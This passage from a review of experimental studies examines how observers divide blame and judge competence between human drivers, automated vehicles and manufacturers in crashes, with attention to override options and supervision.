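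Visual Expert, a human-factors consultant's website, reports that even fairly short sessions of monitoring a highly automated vehicle make people less vigilant, slower to respond and more likely to crash. It adds that the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, accepts that humans are very poor at this kind of monitoring.

The next difficulty is the takeover itself. A driver whose attention has lapsed has to work out what the traffic and the automation are doing before choosing a response, and only then can steer or brake. A sudden failure may not leave enough time for this. Reacting faster by skipping the first step isn't much help, because a driver who swerves without looking may hit something else.

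The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 is a real example of how little time a driver can have to override. Its software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, an unknown object or a cyclist and braked late as a result, and the test driver noticed the pedestrian only one second before the impact.

This evidence is about supervisors in general, so it can't show that a particular driver was unable to keep watching on a particular evening. Some drivers do take over in time. But when a system depends on constant attention from thousands of people, some of them will predictably be inattentive when they need to take over. Beckers and colleagues suspect that most of the public doesn't know this. They did not tell their participants about the research, and they leave open whether doing so would have changed the ratings.

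### Passengers who have no controls

In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) studied crashes in which the occupant could not override the vehicle. They ran six experiments in China and one in South Korea, with 2,668 participants in total. Participants read about a vehicle that injures a pedestrian. The occupant is the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi, or a passenger in an ordinary taxi with a human driver. Participants who read about the automated vehicles were told that these had no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside could have intervened. In the standard story, the pedestrian suddenly crosses a city road while the occupant is looking at a phone.

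In most of the experiments, participants divided ten points of responsibility between the occupant and one other party. That party was the manufacturer for the private car, the manufacturer and operator for the driverless taxi, and the driver for the ordinary taxi. Participants divided the points three times, once each for causing the injury, deserving blame and being legally responsible. The researchers averaged the three answers because they were very similar, so the results don't separate blame from causal or legal responsibility.

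The ordinary taxi passenger is a baseline. Awad and colleagues had already found that participants put some blame on Hank when he was a passenger in a fully automated car, but part of that blame could have come from people who don't like to leave a slider at zero. Those people would presumably also give some blame to an ordinary taxi passenger. If the passenger in a driverless taxi gets more blame, the difference needs another explanation.

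Zhai and colleagues pooled the five experiments in which participants judged, from an outsider's point of view, an occupant who was in the vehicle. Participants assigned the driverless-taxi passenger 0.67 standard deviations more responsibility than the ordinary taxi passenger, and the owner of the private car 1.07 more. A standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. Ownership can explain some of the owner's extra responsibility, but not the difference between the two taxi passengers, since neither owns the vehicle.

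The researchers then varied the set-up. The difference remained when participants rated the parties separately instead of sharing out a fixed total, and when they imagined being the occupant themselves, although self-interest should have led them to excuse a person with no controls. In another version, the person had ordered the vehicle by phone and was still waiting for it when it hit the pedestrian. Participants still blamed the owner of the private car more than somebody waiting for an ordinary taxi, by 0.7 of a point out of ten. They blamed somebody waiting for a driverless taxi about as much as somebody waiting for an ordinary one.

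Zhai and colleagues found that participants in China and South Korea rated the three occupants as having about the same control over the driving, so confusion about who was in control probably doesn't explain the extra responsibility assigned to users of driverless vehicles. In the final experiment, with 369 people, participants did agree more strongly that these users should have foreseen such an accident and its consequences, which accounted statistically for part of the extra responsibility. But participants answered the questions about foresight after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have been justifying a judgement they had already made.

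Zhai and colleagues describe the occupants' responsibility as partial or secondary, so these participants did not mainly blame the passenger. The comparison also replaces a human taxi driver with a company, which is a weakness because a driver is easier to blame. Participants may have excused the ordinary taxi passenger because the driver was so obviously at fault. Rating the parties separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

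Surgery provides a rough parallel. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports a survey on who was responsible when patients were harmed, with separate results for different degrees of automation. When the robot made most or all of the decisions, 39.5 per cent of answers named the surgeon, 25.1 per cent the manufacturer and 21.3 per cent the hospital. When the robot only carried out the surgeon's plan and then malfunctioned, 63.4 per cent named the manufacturer. Handing over the decisions therefore did not reduce the blame placed on surgeons, though the scenarios also differed in what went wrong. In the most automated cases, the manufacturer and hospital together were named more often than the surgeon, which fits what Arnestad and colleagues found for their surgical robot.

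The article *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* connects this survey with the "moral crumple zone", an idea the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish set out in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

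Robyn is a good example of Elish's moral crumple zone, with around 80 points of responsibility while the manufacturer gets much less. The owner in the manual-mode studies is only a partial example, because the manual mode moves some liability away from the manufacturer but leaves it with most. The driverless-taxi passenger fits even less well, because participants still mainly blame the company. In each case, the label assumes that the human doesn't deserve the blame, which needs a separate argument.

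### Whether the blame is fair

The usual argument is that people deserve blame for an outcome only if they were able to prevent it. A supervisor who notices too late, or whose attention has lapsed, is not able to prevent the crash and so, by this argument, does not deserve blame for it.

Aristotle held that a responsible person must have control over an action and know what they are doing. Philosophers now call the first requirement the control principle. Zhai and colleagues cite the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who apply it to fully automated cars. They argue that it would be wrong to blame the occupant of such a car for a death, because the occupant has no duty to watch the road and no means of intervening. Beckers and colleagues argue for a graded version of the principle, in which a supervisor who is less able to act deserves less of the responsibility and the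 manufacturer takes on the rest.

The excuse that a supervisor couldn't act in time is weak if the supervisor could have acted earlier. Robyn couldn't take over when the alarm sounded, but could have put the news away a minute before. Lawyers call this argument *actio libera in causa*, an action that is free in its cause. The standard example is a drunk driver who is too impaired to brake in time but can't use that as an excuse, because getting drunk and then driving was a free choice. Dinerstein reports that Arnestad and colleagues consider their results consistent with this principle. Many of Robyn's critics made much the same argument without using the legal term.

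The reply works only if the earlier choice was free and careless, and the person could have foreseen that it might leave them unable to act. If the choice did not have to be careless, the reply would apply to far too many cases. For example, somebody who has a first, unexpected heart attack at the wheel chose to drive that day and would not have crashed otherwise, but that choice was not careless.

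Reading the news for several minutes in a Level 2 car meets all of these conditions. The driver has agreed to supervise, knows that the system can fail, and stops watching on purpose. A driver who keeps using the system on a road where it has failed before is in a similar position. Looking for a podcast for a few seconds is a milder case, because drivers of ordinary cars do similar things, but it is still a choice.

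The reply is much harder to apply to a driver whose mind wandered. That driver never decided to stop paying attention, so the free choice has to be an earlier one, such as turning the system on. But the manufacturer sold the system for that use, and the monotony of supervising it helped to cause the lapse. A driver who knows from experience that their attention drifts and carries on anyway might be careless, but one who doesn't know that automation has this effect could hardly have foreseen the lapse.

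The reply does not apply to an attentive supervisor who has one second to react. This driver did everything the role requires, and their only earlier choice was to use a legal product as its maker intended. The same is true of a Level 3 driver who looks away from the road, as the system allows, and gets an alert too late. Blaming either driver for the crash would require a different argument, perhaps that anyone who uses such a car accepts responsibility for whatever it does. That is a reasonable argument for making them pay for damage, but a poor one for criticising them morally.

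The manual-mode stories are more surprising. The owner in the 2035 story reduced the danger to everybody by choosing the automated mode, because the car was safer than human drivers. The reply therefore doesn't justify the extra blame, even though the owner chose freely and might have foreseen that the car could fail one day. It may, however, describe how participants were thinking. As a justification, it is even weaker for the driverless-taxi passenger, who chose a ride and had no way to take over.

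Beckers and colleagues found no clear difference in blame between reading the news and daydreaming, although observers who applied the reply carefully would have blamed Robyn more for reading the news. Observers may have had an earlier choice in mind, the decision to drive a partially automated car at all, which Robyn made in all five versions. That would explain why the type of distraction mattered so little, and it fits with the foresight that Zhai's participants expected of passengers. It would also mean that observers blamed Robyn largely for a choice that was not careless.

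Luck complicates blame even in the clear cases. Suppose two drivers read the same article for the same three minutes, and one crashes because only that driver's car meets a situation it can't handle. Both drivers were equally careless. Philosophers call this moral luck, and they disagree about whether it should affect how much blame a person deserves. The reply shows that the driver who crashed was at fault, but not whether that driver deserves more blame than the other.

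The reply also does not explain why observers were so lenient with the manufacturer. A manufacturer also makes free choices long before a crash, with far more time to think than a driver has. It can foresee from research on vigilance that drivers will sometimes fail to supervise a car that needs constant supervision. If an earlier choice can make Robyn responsible for failing to act in the final seconds, the decision to build a car that depends on Robyn's attention should count against the manufacturer too.

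## Studies in which the automation is blamed more than the driver

Some studies find that observers judge the human more harshly, but several others report a bias against the machine. The press has presented one of these as showing that people blame the automation more than the driver. Much of the conflict arises because the studies compared different crashes.

An override option can increase the blame people give the human even when they still blame the machine more. Suppose people give a passenger 20 points of blame in a car without controls and 50 in a car with them, and give the machine 70 each time. They blame the machine more in both cars, but the override has more than doubled the human's blame. The manual-mode experiments by Arnestad and colleagues followed this pattern, with the manufacturer in place of the machine.

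### Crashes with a single culprit

The best-known finding that people blame the automation more than the driver comes from Liu and Du's *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2021), a set of four experiments led from Tianjin University in China. Participants read about invented crashes of semi-autonomous cars, some caused by the human and some by the automation. According to a Society for Risk Analysis press release, *People blame a vehicle’s automated system more than its driver*, participants judged the automation's crashes more severe and less acceptable. The size of this difference did not depend on whether the crash was fatal or only caused an injury. Participants also blamed the automation and its manufacturer more, and wanted more compensation for the victim. Liu and Du suspect that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative feelings.

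Liu and Du compared a machine that had caused one crash with a human who had caused another, although the release's title could suggest that participants blamed the machine more than the human for the same crash. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, note that each story made either the driver or the automation solely responsible. The closest match in Awad and Levine's experiments is therefore the bad intervention, where only one driver errs and Hank and the machine received almost equal blame. Liu and Du's result conflicts with that near-tie, but not with the finding about missed interventions, in which both drivers err.

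Zhang and colleagues also point out that Liu and Du's stories called the machine's error a "malfunction" and the human's "inattentiveness". The wording alone could have produced a difference, though in which direction isn't clear. A malfunction might suggest a defective product that should never have gone on sale, or just bad luck. Inattentiveness is a fault, but one that most drivers will recognise in themselves.

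According to PropertyCasualty360's *The road ahead for semi-autonomous vehicle crash liability* (2021), Liu and Du also found that participants were more likely to pass on some of the blame to others when the human caused the crash than when the automation did. The technology was thus less likely than a human driver to share the blame for a crash it caused.

Liu and Du's result is more consistent with studies in which a human or a machine drives alone, with no option to override. Zhang and colleagues asked 206 people in Britain to imagine riding in a car driven by either an experienced human or an advanced autonomous system, both with an impeccable safety record. In five of six situations, participants blamed the system more than the human for the same accident. The exception was a situation in which the car passed a stopped bus and hit pedestrians who stepped out from in front of the bus.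 Participants did not blame the system more after a near miss.

Franklin and colleagues also found more blame for machine drivers, as did *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?* (Hong, Wang and Lanz, 2020). *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same when it tested a new crash story on people and on two of OpenAI's language models.

This bias can be small and may fade as people learn more. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) asked 2,647 people from several countries to act as investigators of a crash at a busy junction. Either a taxi driver or a self-driving car had hit another car and injured its driver. Given few details, participants assigned the self-driving car 64.0 points of blame out of 100 and the taxi driver 59.8. They then learned whether the crash was intended, desired, foreseeable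 and preventable, and whether the driver had tried to prevent it. After that, the average ratings no longer differed significantly.

The difference was larger for the company behind the car. Participants gave it 68.4 points when the car drove itself and 34.8 when the company employed the taxi driver.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, used stories in which a human and a machine acted independently, with neither supervising the other. Across three studies with 628 participants, covering driving, medicine and military decisions, people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that agent was human or machine. In the third study, more blame for the human meant less for the machine, and vice versa. In Awad and Levine's missed interventions, by contrast, a human partner reduced the machine's blame, while a machine partner hardly changed Hank's.

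### Crashes with a human on board to supervise

Copp, Cabell and Kemmelmeier (2021), in *Plenty of blame to go around*, based their story on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Kate, an experienced test driver for a car company, is looking at her phone when her car hits and kills a pedestrian who is crossing the road illegally. The researchers told participants that the technology needed constant human oversight, that it didn't, or nothing about oversight. In a fourth version, the self-driving mode was off. Participants on Mechanical Turk, 310 in the first study and 260 in the second, separately rated how responsible Kate, the company and the pedestrian were, from 0 to 100. They also rated how far nobody was responsible. These are the averages for Kate and the company:

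| Version | Kate, Study 1 | Company, Study 1 | Kate, Study 2 | Company, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving mode off | 74.2 | 39.5 | 65.5 | 34.1 |
| Oversight required | 74.2 | 51.6 | 60.3 | 59.3 |
| Oversight not required | 61.3 | 64.2 | 49.8 | 56.6 |
| Oversight not mentioned | 62.7 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 58.1 |

Participants never held Kate significantly less responsible than the company, so these studies don't show a bias against automation. But Copp and colleagues overstate the opposite case when they describe "a stark asymmetry" against humans, because their overall averages include the version in which Kate drove the car herself. With the self-driving mode on, participants held her significantly more responsible than the company in only one of the six cases, when oversight was required in Study 1. In Study 2, Kate and the company each averaged about 58 points across the three self-driving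 versions.

Participants didn't rate the machine, so the comparison is between an employee and her employer. Kate was also on her phone in every version, so some of her score may reflect disapproval of using a phone behind the wheel, even when the company had said that nobody needed to watch the road.

Participants rated Kate as more responsible when they were told that oversight was required than when they were told it wasn't, by 13 points in Study 1 and 11 in Study 2. The company's rating fell by 13 points in Study 1 but did not fall in Study 2. Requiring drivers to supervise may therefore not reduce the company's blame, although it is likely to increase the driver's.

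When oversight was required, 33 per cent of participants in Study 1 and 55 per cent in Study 2 also said the company's chief executive should be held criminally responsible, compared with 56 and 58 per cent for Kate. Even when the self-driving mode was off and Kate was driving, 27 and 32 per cent said the same of the chief executive, so some participants seem ready to punish a company whatever its technology did.

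In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, Pöllänen, Read and colleagues surveyed 396 Australians, recruited mainly through social media, email lists and a pool of students. Each participant read that a manual, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous car had hit a pedestrian who was crossing at an intersection. The researchers defined a semi-autonomous car as one that drives itself but relies on the human to take over on request, which is close to SAE Level 3. They defined a fully autonomous car as one with no steering wheel or pedals. Participants rated each of five parties from 1 (no blame) to 7 (a lot of blame).

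| Party | Manual car | Semi-autonomous car | Fully autonomous car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or user | 5.28 | 5.43 | 2.54 |
| Vehicle | 1.71 | 3.52 | 4.07 |
| Manufacturer | 1.59 | 4.08 | 5.30 |
| Government | 1.79 | 2.63 | 3.43 |
| Pedestrian | 4.25 | 3.60 | 3.71 |

Participants blamed the human most when the car was semi-autonomous and the manufacturer most when it was fully autonomous. They also blamed the fully autonomous vehicle more than its user. Giving the human controls can therefore change whether the human or the automation is blamed more, even with the same method and population.

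The story left out who had made a mistake and whether the semi-autonomous car had signalled the human to take over. If there was no signal, the user had done nothing wrong under the definition that participants had just read. Participants still blamed the user about as much as they blamed the driver of a manual car.

The people most likely to supervise an automated vehicle may hold themselves most responsible for a crash. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports a survey of 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, about ambulances whose crews didn't have to use the steering wheel or pedals. Asked who would be most responsible for a crash on a non-emergency trip, 21 chose the crew on board, eight chose the system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For an emergency trip,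 the numbers were 19, nine and six. The 18 who chose the crew both times assigned it about 85 per cent of the responsibility on average.

These respondents would be expected to blame the manufacturer out of self-interest, since they might be the crew. They also trusted the ambulance less on emergency trips, but 30 of the 34 named the same party for both kinds of trip. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi suggest that the respondents' judgements may reflect a sense of professional duty.

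The sample is tiny, though, so the true share of such staff who would choose the crew on a non-emergency trip could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 76 per cent. The survey also didn't describe the crash or specify whether the crew could have intervened.

### What could explain the conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once. In this comparison, a dash marks a detail that the published summaries don't give.

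| Study | Who could override | Who erred | Whom participants judged, and how | Harm | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and Levine, shared-control cars | The secondary driver, human or machine | One driver or both | Human, and car or manufacturer; separately | Death | The human if both erred; otherwise whoever erred |
| Liu and Du | The human | The human or the automation | Human, automation, manufacturer; — | Injury or death | The automation, compared with a human who caused a similar crash |
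| Zhang and colleagues, first experiment | Nobody | Open to interpretation | Human or machine driver, and third parties; separately | Near miss to injury | The machine in five of six situations |
| Stojilović and colleagues | Nobody | Unclear at first | Human or machine driver, company, victim and others; separately | Injury | The machine slightly, until participants learned more |
| Meier and colleagues | Nobody | Varied | Human and machine; — | — | Whoever broke a norm |
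| Copp and colleagues | Kate, when the car drove itself | Kate, on her phone, and the car | Driver, company, pedestrian, nobody; separately | Death | Kate or neither |
| Pöllänen and colleagues | The human, in the semi-autonomous car | Not stated | Five parties; separately | None or death | The human if able to take over; the manufacturer if not |
| Yamazoe and Yamaguchi | Not stated | Not stated | Crew, fire department, system or manufacturer, other; one choice, then its share | Not stated | The crew |

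The best-supported explanation is that people blame the human more than the machine mainly when both have made errors. Awad and Levine varied who erred within the same experiments, and the human was blamed more only when both drivers erred. In Liu and Du's stories, only one party was at fault, so that gap couldn't appear. This explains why their participants didn't blame the human more, but not why they blamed the machine more. The studies with a single driver are more helpful on that second point, because they suggest a modest bias against machines that no human was supposed to correct.

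Supervision may also matter. Meier and colleagues' stories had no supervisor, and people treated human and machine alike. But those stories differed from Awad and Levine's in other ways, including their subjects. A convincing test would use one story and vary only whether the human supervised the machine.

The result also depends on which parties count as "the automation". In Pöllänen and colleagues' study, people blamed the human in a semi-autonomous car more than either the vehicle or the manufacturer. If the scale started at zero instead of one, the human's blame rating would be 4.4, the vehicle's 2.5 and the manufacturer's 3.1. The vehicle and manufacturer would total 5.6, so a researcher who combined them could report that people blamed the technology more than the human. That total may count the same failure twice, because people who blame a car may be blaming its maker.

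Crash severity does little to explain why results differ between studies. Fatal crashes appear in studies with results on both sides, and in the Australian survey, whether the pedestrian was unhurt or killed didn't significantly change how blame varied with the type of car. Only the blame given to the government clearly rose when the pedestrian died. The difference between a collision and a near miss, which Zhang and colleagues compared, may matter more than the difference between injury and death.

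How participants gave their ratings also seems unlikely to explain much, since Zhai and colleagues got the same pattern from divided and separate ratings, but small details can still move the averages. Copp and colleagues started their sliders at 50 in Study 1 and at 0 in Study 2, and Kate's average was 8.5 points lower in Study 2. Few participants had left a slider untouched, but the starting point may still have influenced where the others moved theirs.

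Earlier studies in the United States and China, from which Chu and colleagues took their first experiments, both found more blame for machines, so the bias isn't peculiar to one country. The ambulance survey's results could reflect Japanese attitudes, but they could also reflect the habits of the fire service or the views of one station.

### What an override adds

Liu and Du's experiments can't show whether an override raises the human's blame, because all their cars had a human who could take over. The ambulance survey can't show it either. In the Australian survey, which can, the human's blame rose from 2.54 for the fully autonomous car to 5.43 for the semi-autonomous one. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is a rise from about 26 to 74, which is larger than Hank's rise from 33 to 70.

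The Australian story never mentions a decision to let the pedestrian be hit, so such a decision can't explain the increase, though it might have for Hank. The two cars still differ in more than their controls, since the semi-autonomous car's user is expected to respond to a request, and participants had to imagine the fully autonomous car in the future. But this is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to Mechanical Turk participants or to stories in which somebody knowingly lets a person die.

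The human's extra blame also added less to the total here than in Hank's case. The five average ratings add up to 19.3 for the semi-autonomous car and 19.1 for the fully autonomous one, so lower scores for the manufacturer, the government and the vehicle nearly offset the human's higher score. The combined total for Hank and the machine rose by more than 21 points.

Copp and colleagues describe a related experiment by McManus and Rutchick (2019) about crashes in which someone was bound to die. Participants blamed the car's owner less than a manual driver when the car was in full control, unless he had programmed it himself. They blamed him about as much as a manual driver when he could have overridden the car, and more when he did override it.

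Human supervisors and manual drivers also received similar scores. In Study 1, Copp and colleagues' participants gave Kate 74.2 points both when she was driving and when she was required to oversee the car. In Study 2, the two scores were 65.5 and 60.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Australian participants gave the semi-autonomous car's user 5.43 and the manual driver 5.28. Observers in these studies made little or no allowance for the machine doing the driving, even when they also blamed the company or manufacturer heavily.

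Removing the duty to supervise made less difference than removing the controls. Kate's score fell by 11 to 13 points when the company no longer required oversight, while the Australian user's was 48 points lower on the stretched scale in a car without controls. The stories are too different for an exact comparison; Kate, for example, was an employee on her phone. Copp and colleagues suggest that even when a manufacturer says nobody needs to watch the road, observers may doubt that this excuses the person inside, who still chose to set the car going. None of these studies removed the duty and the controls separately in the same story, so they can't show how much of the blame comes from each.

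## How competent the human and the machine are judged to be

An observer can blame Hank heavily for a death and still think he drives well, so judgements of competence are separate from judgements of blame. Researchers have hardly studied whether an override option changes how competent the human or the machine seems. The most direct evidence comes from Studies 1 and 2 by Awad and colleagues, which included two questions about how competent each driver was. In the shared-control cars, participants rated the human and the machine about equally, both before and after reading about a crash. But the researchers published no comparison between cars with and without an override, so its effect on perceived competence is still unknown.

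### Ratings before and after a crash

In Study 1, participants first read a short description of the car. Those assigned to the human-machine car learned that a person with a driving licence drove it most of the time, and that its software could override that person if needed. Participants then rated how competent the person and the robocar were at driving, on a scale from 0 to 100, before reading about the man on the mountain road. Participants in Study 2 rated competence after each story, along with blame and causal responsibility.

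Both the human and the machine were rated less competent after a missed intervention than before any crash, by about the same amount. The lower ratings come from Study 2, in May 2017, and the higher ones from Study 1, four months later. No participant gave both ratings, so the comparison doesn't directly show that people lost confidence in either driver. The crash is the most likely reason for the difference, because both groups came from Mechanical Turk and were similar in age and education, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

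The Study 2 ratings also combine opinions of the car and of its manufacturer, whereas everybody in Study 1 rated the car. People might well think a company is incompetent for selling a car whose brakes fail, even if they don't think its software steers badly. The failed brakes also make the ratings of the car harder to interpret, because the robocar is both the driver and the vehicle.

A comparison within Study 2 avoids most of these problems. After a missed intervention, participants gave the human about 17 points more blame than the machine, but rated the two about equally competent. If they had blamed the human more because they thought he was the worse driver, his competence rating should have been lower than the machine's.

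### Whether competence explains blame

Awad and colleagues asked about competence because people sometimes blame an agent less for a bad outcome when they think it couldn't do the job reliably. An observer with a low opinion of self-driving software might blame it less, as they might a learner, leaving the human with more blame than the machine.

This explanation requires that observers think the machine less competent than the human, and that they blame it less for that reason. Participants rated the two about equally competent, so the explanation fails. Awad and colleagues concluded that competence did not mediate blame, meaning that judgements of competence did not explain why the type of driver affected the blame ratings.

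That conclusion is plausible but reported in little detail. The preprint shows the competence ratings in a chart but doesn't give the averages or any mediation statistics in the text. Awad and Levine left the claim out of the published paper, where they mentioned competence only in describing their methods and put the results in a supplement.

Equal averages also don't rule out an effect of competence on blame. Awad and colleagues noted before presenting their results that people who think a machine is unreliable might blame the manufacturer more for putting it on the road. If some participants excused the machine because it was a weak driver while others condemned the company for selling it, the two reactions could cancel out in the averages.

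### The comparison nobody has published

Participants in Study 2 who read about an ordinary car or a fully automated car also rated competence, so there are ratings for a machine that Hank could override and for one that he couldn't. The published charts cover only the two shared-control cars, but Awad and Levine put their raw data online, so another researcher should be able to compare these ratings.

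Between 190 and 200 people read about each car. Groups of that size give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, which is fairly small. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed.

Comparing competence ratings between the two cars would be more useful for the machine than for Hank. The software makes the same mistake in both cars, so a difference in its rating could reasonably be attributed to the override and how Hank used it. Hank's competence ratings would be hard to compare, like his blame ratings, because he decides to let the man die in only one of the two cars.

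The data also can't show what people think of a car without an override before it crashes. Only Study 1 has ratings from before the crash, and all four of its cars had a secondary driver who could override the primary one.

### What observers might conclude from an override

Somebody decided to give Hank an override, and observers may draw conclusions from that decision. They could draw quite different ones.

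Observers might conclude from the override that the machine can't be trusted alone. The maker knows far more than they do about how well the software drives, and a maker with full confidence in it would leave the override out, because controls cost money and let a passenger spoil a correct decision. Since this maker included one, the software presumably fails sometimes. An observer who reasons this way should rate the machine lower than the same software in a car without an override, even before anything has gone wrong. The observer might also rate Hank higher, because the maker apparently expects him to catch mistakes.

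The argument's weak point is its assumption that a maker confident in its software would leave out the override. Such a maker might still include one because the law requires it or because buyers want it, as most people in Arnestad and colleagues' survey did. An observer who knows that people like having an override should therefore infer very little about the software from its presence.

Observers might instead conclude that the company is careful. An airliner with two engines can fly on one, and few passengers take the second engine as evidence that the first is bad. A company that adds a safeguard it hardly expects anyone to need has probably tested its software thoroughly too, and an observer who thinks so should rate the company higher. The software's rating might also rise, but it needn't, since a backup can make a car safer without making its software more skilful. To tell these possibilities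 apart, researchers would have to analyse ratings of the car and the company separately, which Awad and colleagues could have done with Study 2.

Finally, observers might infer nothing about skill from an override option. In many older cars the front passenger could reach the handbrake, and people didn't think less of the driver for it. An observer who distinguishes being allowed to act from being good at driving should give the same competence ratings with or without an override.

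This is how each conclusion should change the ratings before any crash, compared with the same car without an override:

| What observers conclude from a human's override | Machine's competence | Company's competence | Human's competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine can't be trusted alone | Lower | Lower or unchanged | Higher or unchanged |
| The maker is careful | Higher or unchanged | Higher | Unchanged |
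| Nothing about skill | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Study 1 is a rough test of the idea that an override is a sign of distrust. If people assume that whoever holds the override is the more trusted driver, they should rate that driver as more competent. Participants rated Hank and the machine about equally, both in the car where Hank held the override and in the car where the machine did, which counts against a strong version of the idea.

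It doesn't rule the idea out, though. Being given most of the driving is also a sign of trust, and each shared-control car gives that job to one driver and the final say to the other. Participants may have noticed both signs, and the two may have cancelled out. Comparing cars with and without an override would avoid this problem, because the machine would be the primary driver in both.

### What people think each driver is good at

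People may also expect humans and machines to be good at different parts of driving. Zhang and colleagues tested this to explain why the crash by the stopped bus was the exception in their first experiment. They suspected that people expect a human driver who sees a bus to anticipate pedestrians, but expect a machine to react better to something sudden.

In a second experiment, 200 people in Britain read about crashes and near misses that came with more or less warning. In one scene, a pedestrian at the kerb either looked both ways before stepping into the road or stepped into it backwards. In another, two people at the kerb were either quarrelling fiercely or chatting pleasantly when one of them stepped into the road. Participants blamed the human more when there was plenty of warning, and the machine more when there was little. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people blame each driver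 most for failing at what they expect that driver to do well.

The effect was small, accounting for about two per cent of the variation in blame. A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues never asked participants how capable they thought the drivers were. They inferred these beliefs from the pattern of blame, then used them to explain the same pattern. Participants might instead have been judging carelessness. A person who sees a quarrel at the kerb and doesn't slow down seems careless, but many people would hesitate to call software careless, however well they thought it could drive.

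The experiments came close to measuring competence by asking participants how far they trusted the driver or the system to operate safely in future. In the first experiment, participants trusted the machine less than the human, although its safety record was equally good. This was true even after the crash by the bus, for which they blamed the human more. As in Study 2, people did not think less of the driver they blamed more. However, trust is broader than competence, and someone could think a machine skilful but still be reluctant to depend on it.

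Participants' trust in a particular machine after an incident correlated strongly (around 0.6) with what they had thought of autonomous vehicles beforehand. For human drivers, the correlation was between 0.12 and 0.29. Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that people judge a human driver as an individual but see autonomous vehicles as all much the same. If so, even if a crash lowered Hank's and the robocar's competence ratings equally, the robocar's lower rating might spread to every car of its kind, while Hank's would affect only him.

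Franklin and colleagues tried to measure expectations more directly. In the second of their two studies, 317 participants each read five crash stories about either human or machine drivers and then rated how much they had expected a mistake. The average was 5.35 for machines and 5.02 for humans, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers interpret this to mean that participants saw humans as slightly more competent. However, they devised the question for this study and accept that the stories may have influenced the answers, which participants gave after reading about five mistakes in a row.

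These answers are evidence against the theory that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better, since participants expected more mistakes from the machines and still blamed them more. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard, which is different from having a higher opinion of them. A passenger might think a self-driving car drives slightly worse than a human and still insist that it be nearly perfect before it is allowed on the road. As this would suggest, participants who trusted autonomous vehicles more did blame them more, but trust explained less than three per cent of the variation.

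Participants assigned less blame for mistakes in harder situations. On a 100-point scale, average blame was about 73 in a simple situation, 61 in an unfamiliar one and 47 in a complicated one. Participants also thought the same situation was harder for a machine than for a human. They rated complicated situations as clearly harder than unfamiliar ones for human drivers, but the difference was less clear for machines. This roughly fits the idea that people think machines cope well with complexity but badly with surprises. But participants still blamed machines more than humans for mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Zhang and colleagues argue that difficulty is too broad a category to capture these expectations, because a situation can be hard in several ways.

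No driver in either set of experiments could be overridden, so the results don't directly show how an override affects judgements of competence. They do suggest another way for observers to interpret one. If people think humans are better at anticipating trouble and machines at reacting to it, a car that combines the two looks like a sensible division of labour. The override might then lower the machine's rating for spotting a pedestrian who is about to cross, but not its rating for emergency braking. A single question about competence "at driving" would combine these ratings, which may partly explain why the human and the machine were rated about equal in Studies 1 and 2.

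### Credit for a crash that doesn't happen

Most of this evidence comes from crashes, but people form opinions of a driver mainly from trips on which nothing goes wrong. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) asked 746 people about a driver whose car either crashed or avoided a crash. The car had an AI assistant, either active or inactive, that could give warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated how much they agreed that the driver and the assistant were each responsible for the outcome, from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

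| Change in responsibility when the assistant was active | Driver | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The car crashed | 28 points lower | 47 points higher |
| The car avoided a crash | 43 points lower | 137 points higher |

Participants rated the active assistant as far more responsible for avoiding a crash than for having one, a difference of 86 points. The driver's responsibility rating hardly depended on the outcome. After a crash, participants held the driver much more responsible than the assistant, but when the car avoided one, they held the two about equally responsible.

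Longin and colleagues call this an outcome bias, because the assistant's rating depended on whether the human avoided the crash. The bias may be partly reasonable, since an assistant that gives a good warning has done its job even if the driver ignores it, and participants therefore had grounds for giving it little blame. It is harder to explain why the driver who acted on the warning didn't get more of the credit.

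In a follow-up with 194 people, the researchers described the warning system without mentioning AI, and the car always crashed. In the main analysis, whether the system was active made no statistically significant difference to either rating. Participants in both studies mostly saw the system as a tool, so the AI label seems to have affected how they divided responsibility but not what they thought the system was.

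Longin and colleagues didn't ask how competent the driver or the assistant was, which is a different question from who was responsible for a good outcome. They also ran the crash and no-crash stories in separate stages, so the comparison between outcomes is less reliable than the one between active and inactive assistants. Their assistant could only warn the driver, whereas the machine in a human-machine car can take over.

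Even with these limits, the study suggests that researchers could get a one-sided picture by asking about competence only after failures. It also raises the awkward question of who gets credit when a machine-human car stops for a pedestrian while Hank sits with a hand near the override button. Observers could credit the machine for stopping or Hank for being ready. They might also credit Hank for the skill involved in leaving the machine alone.

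### Competence at supervising

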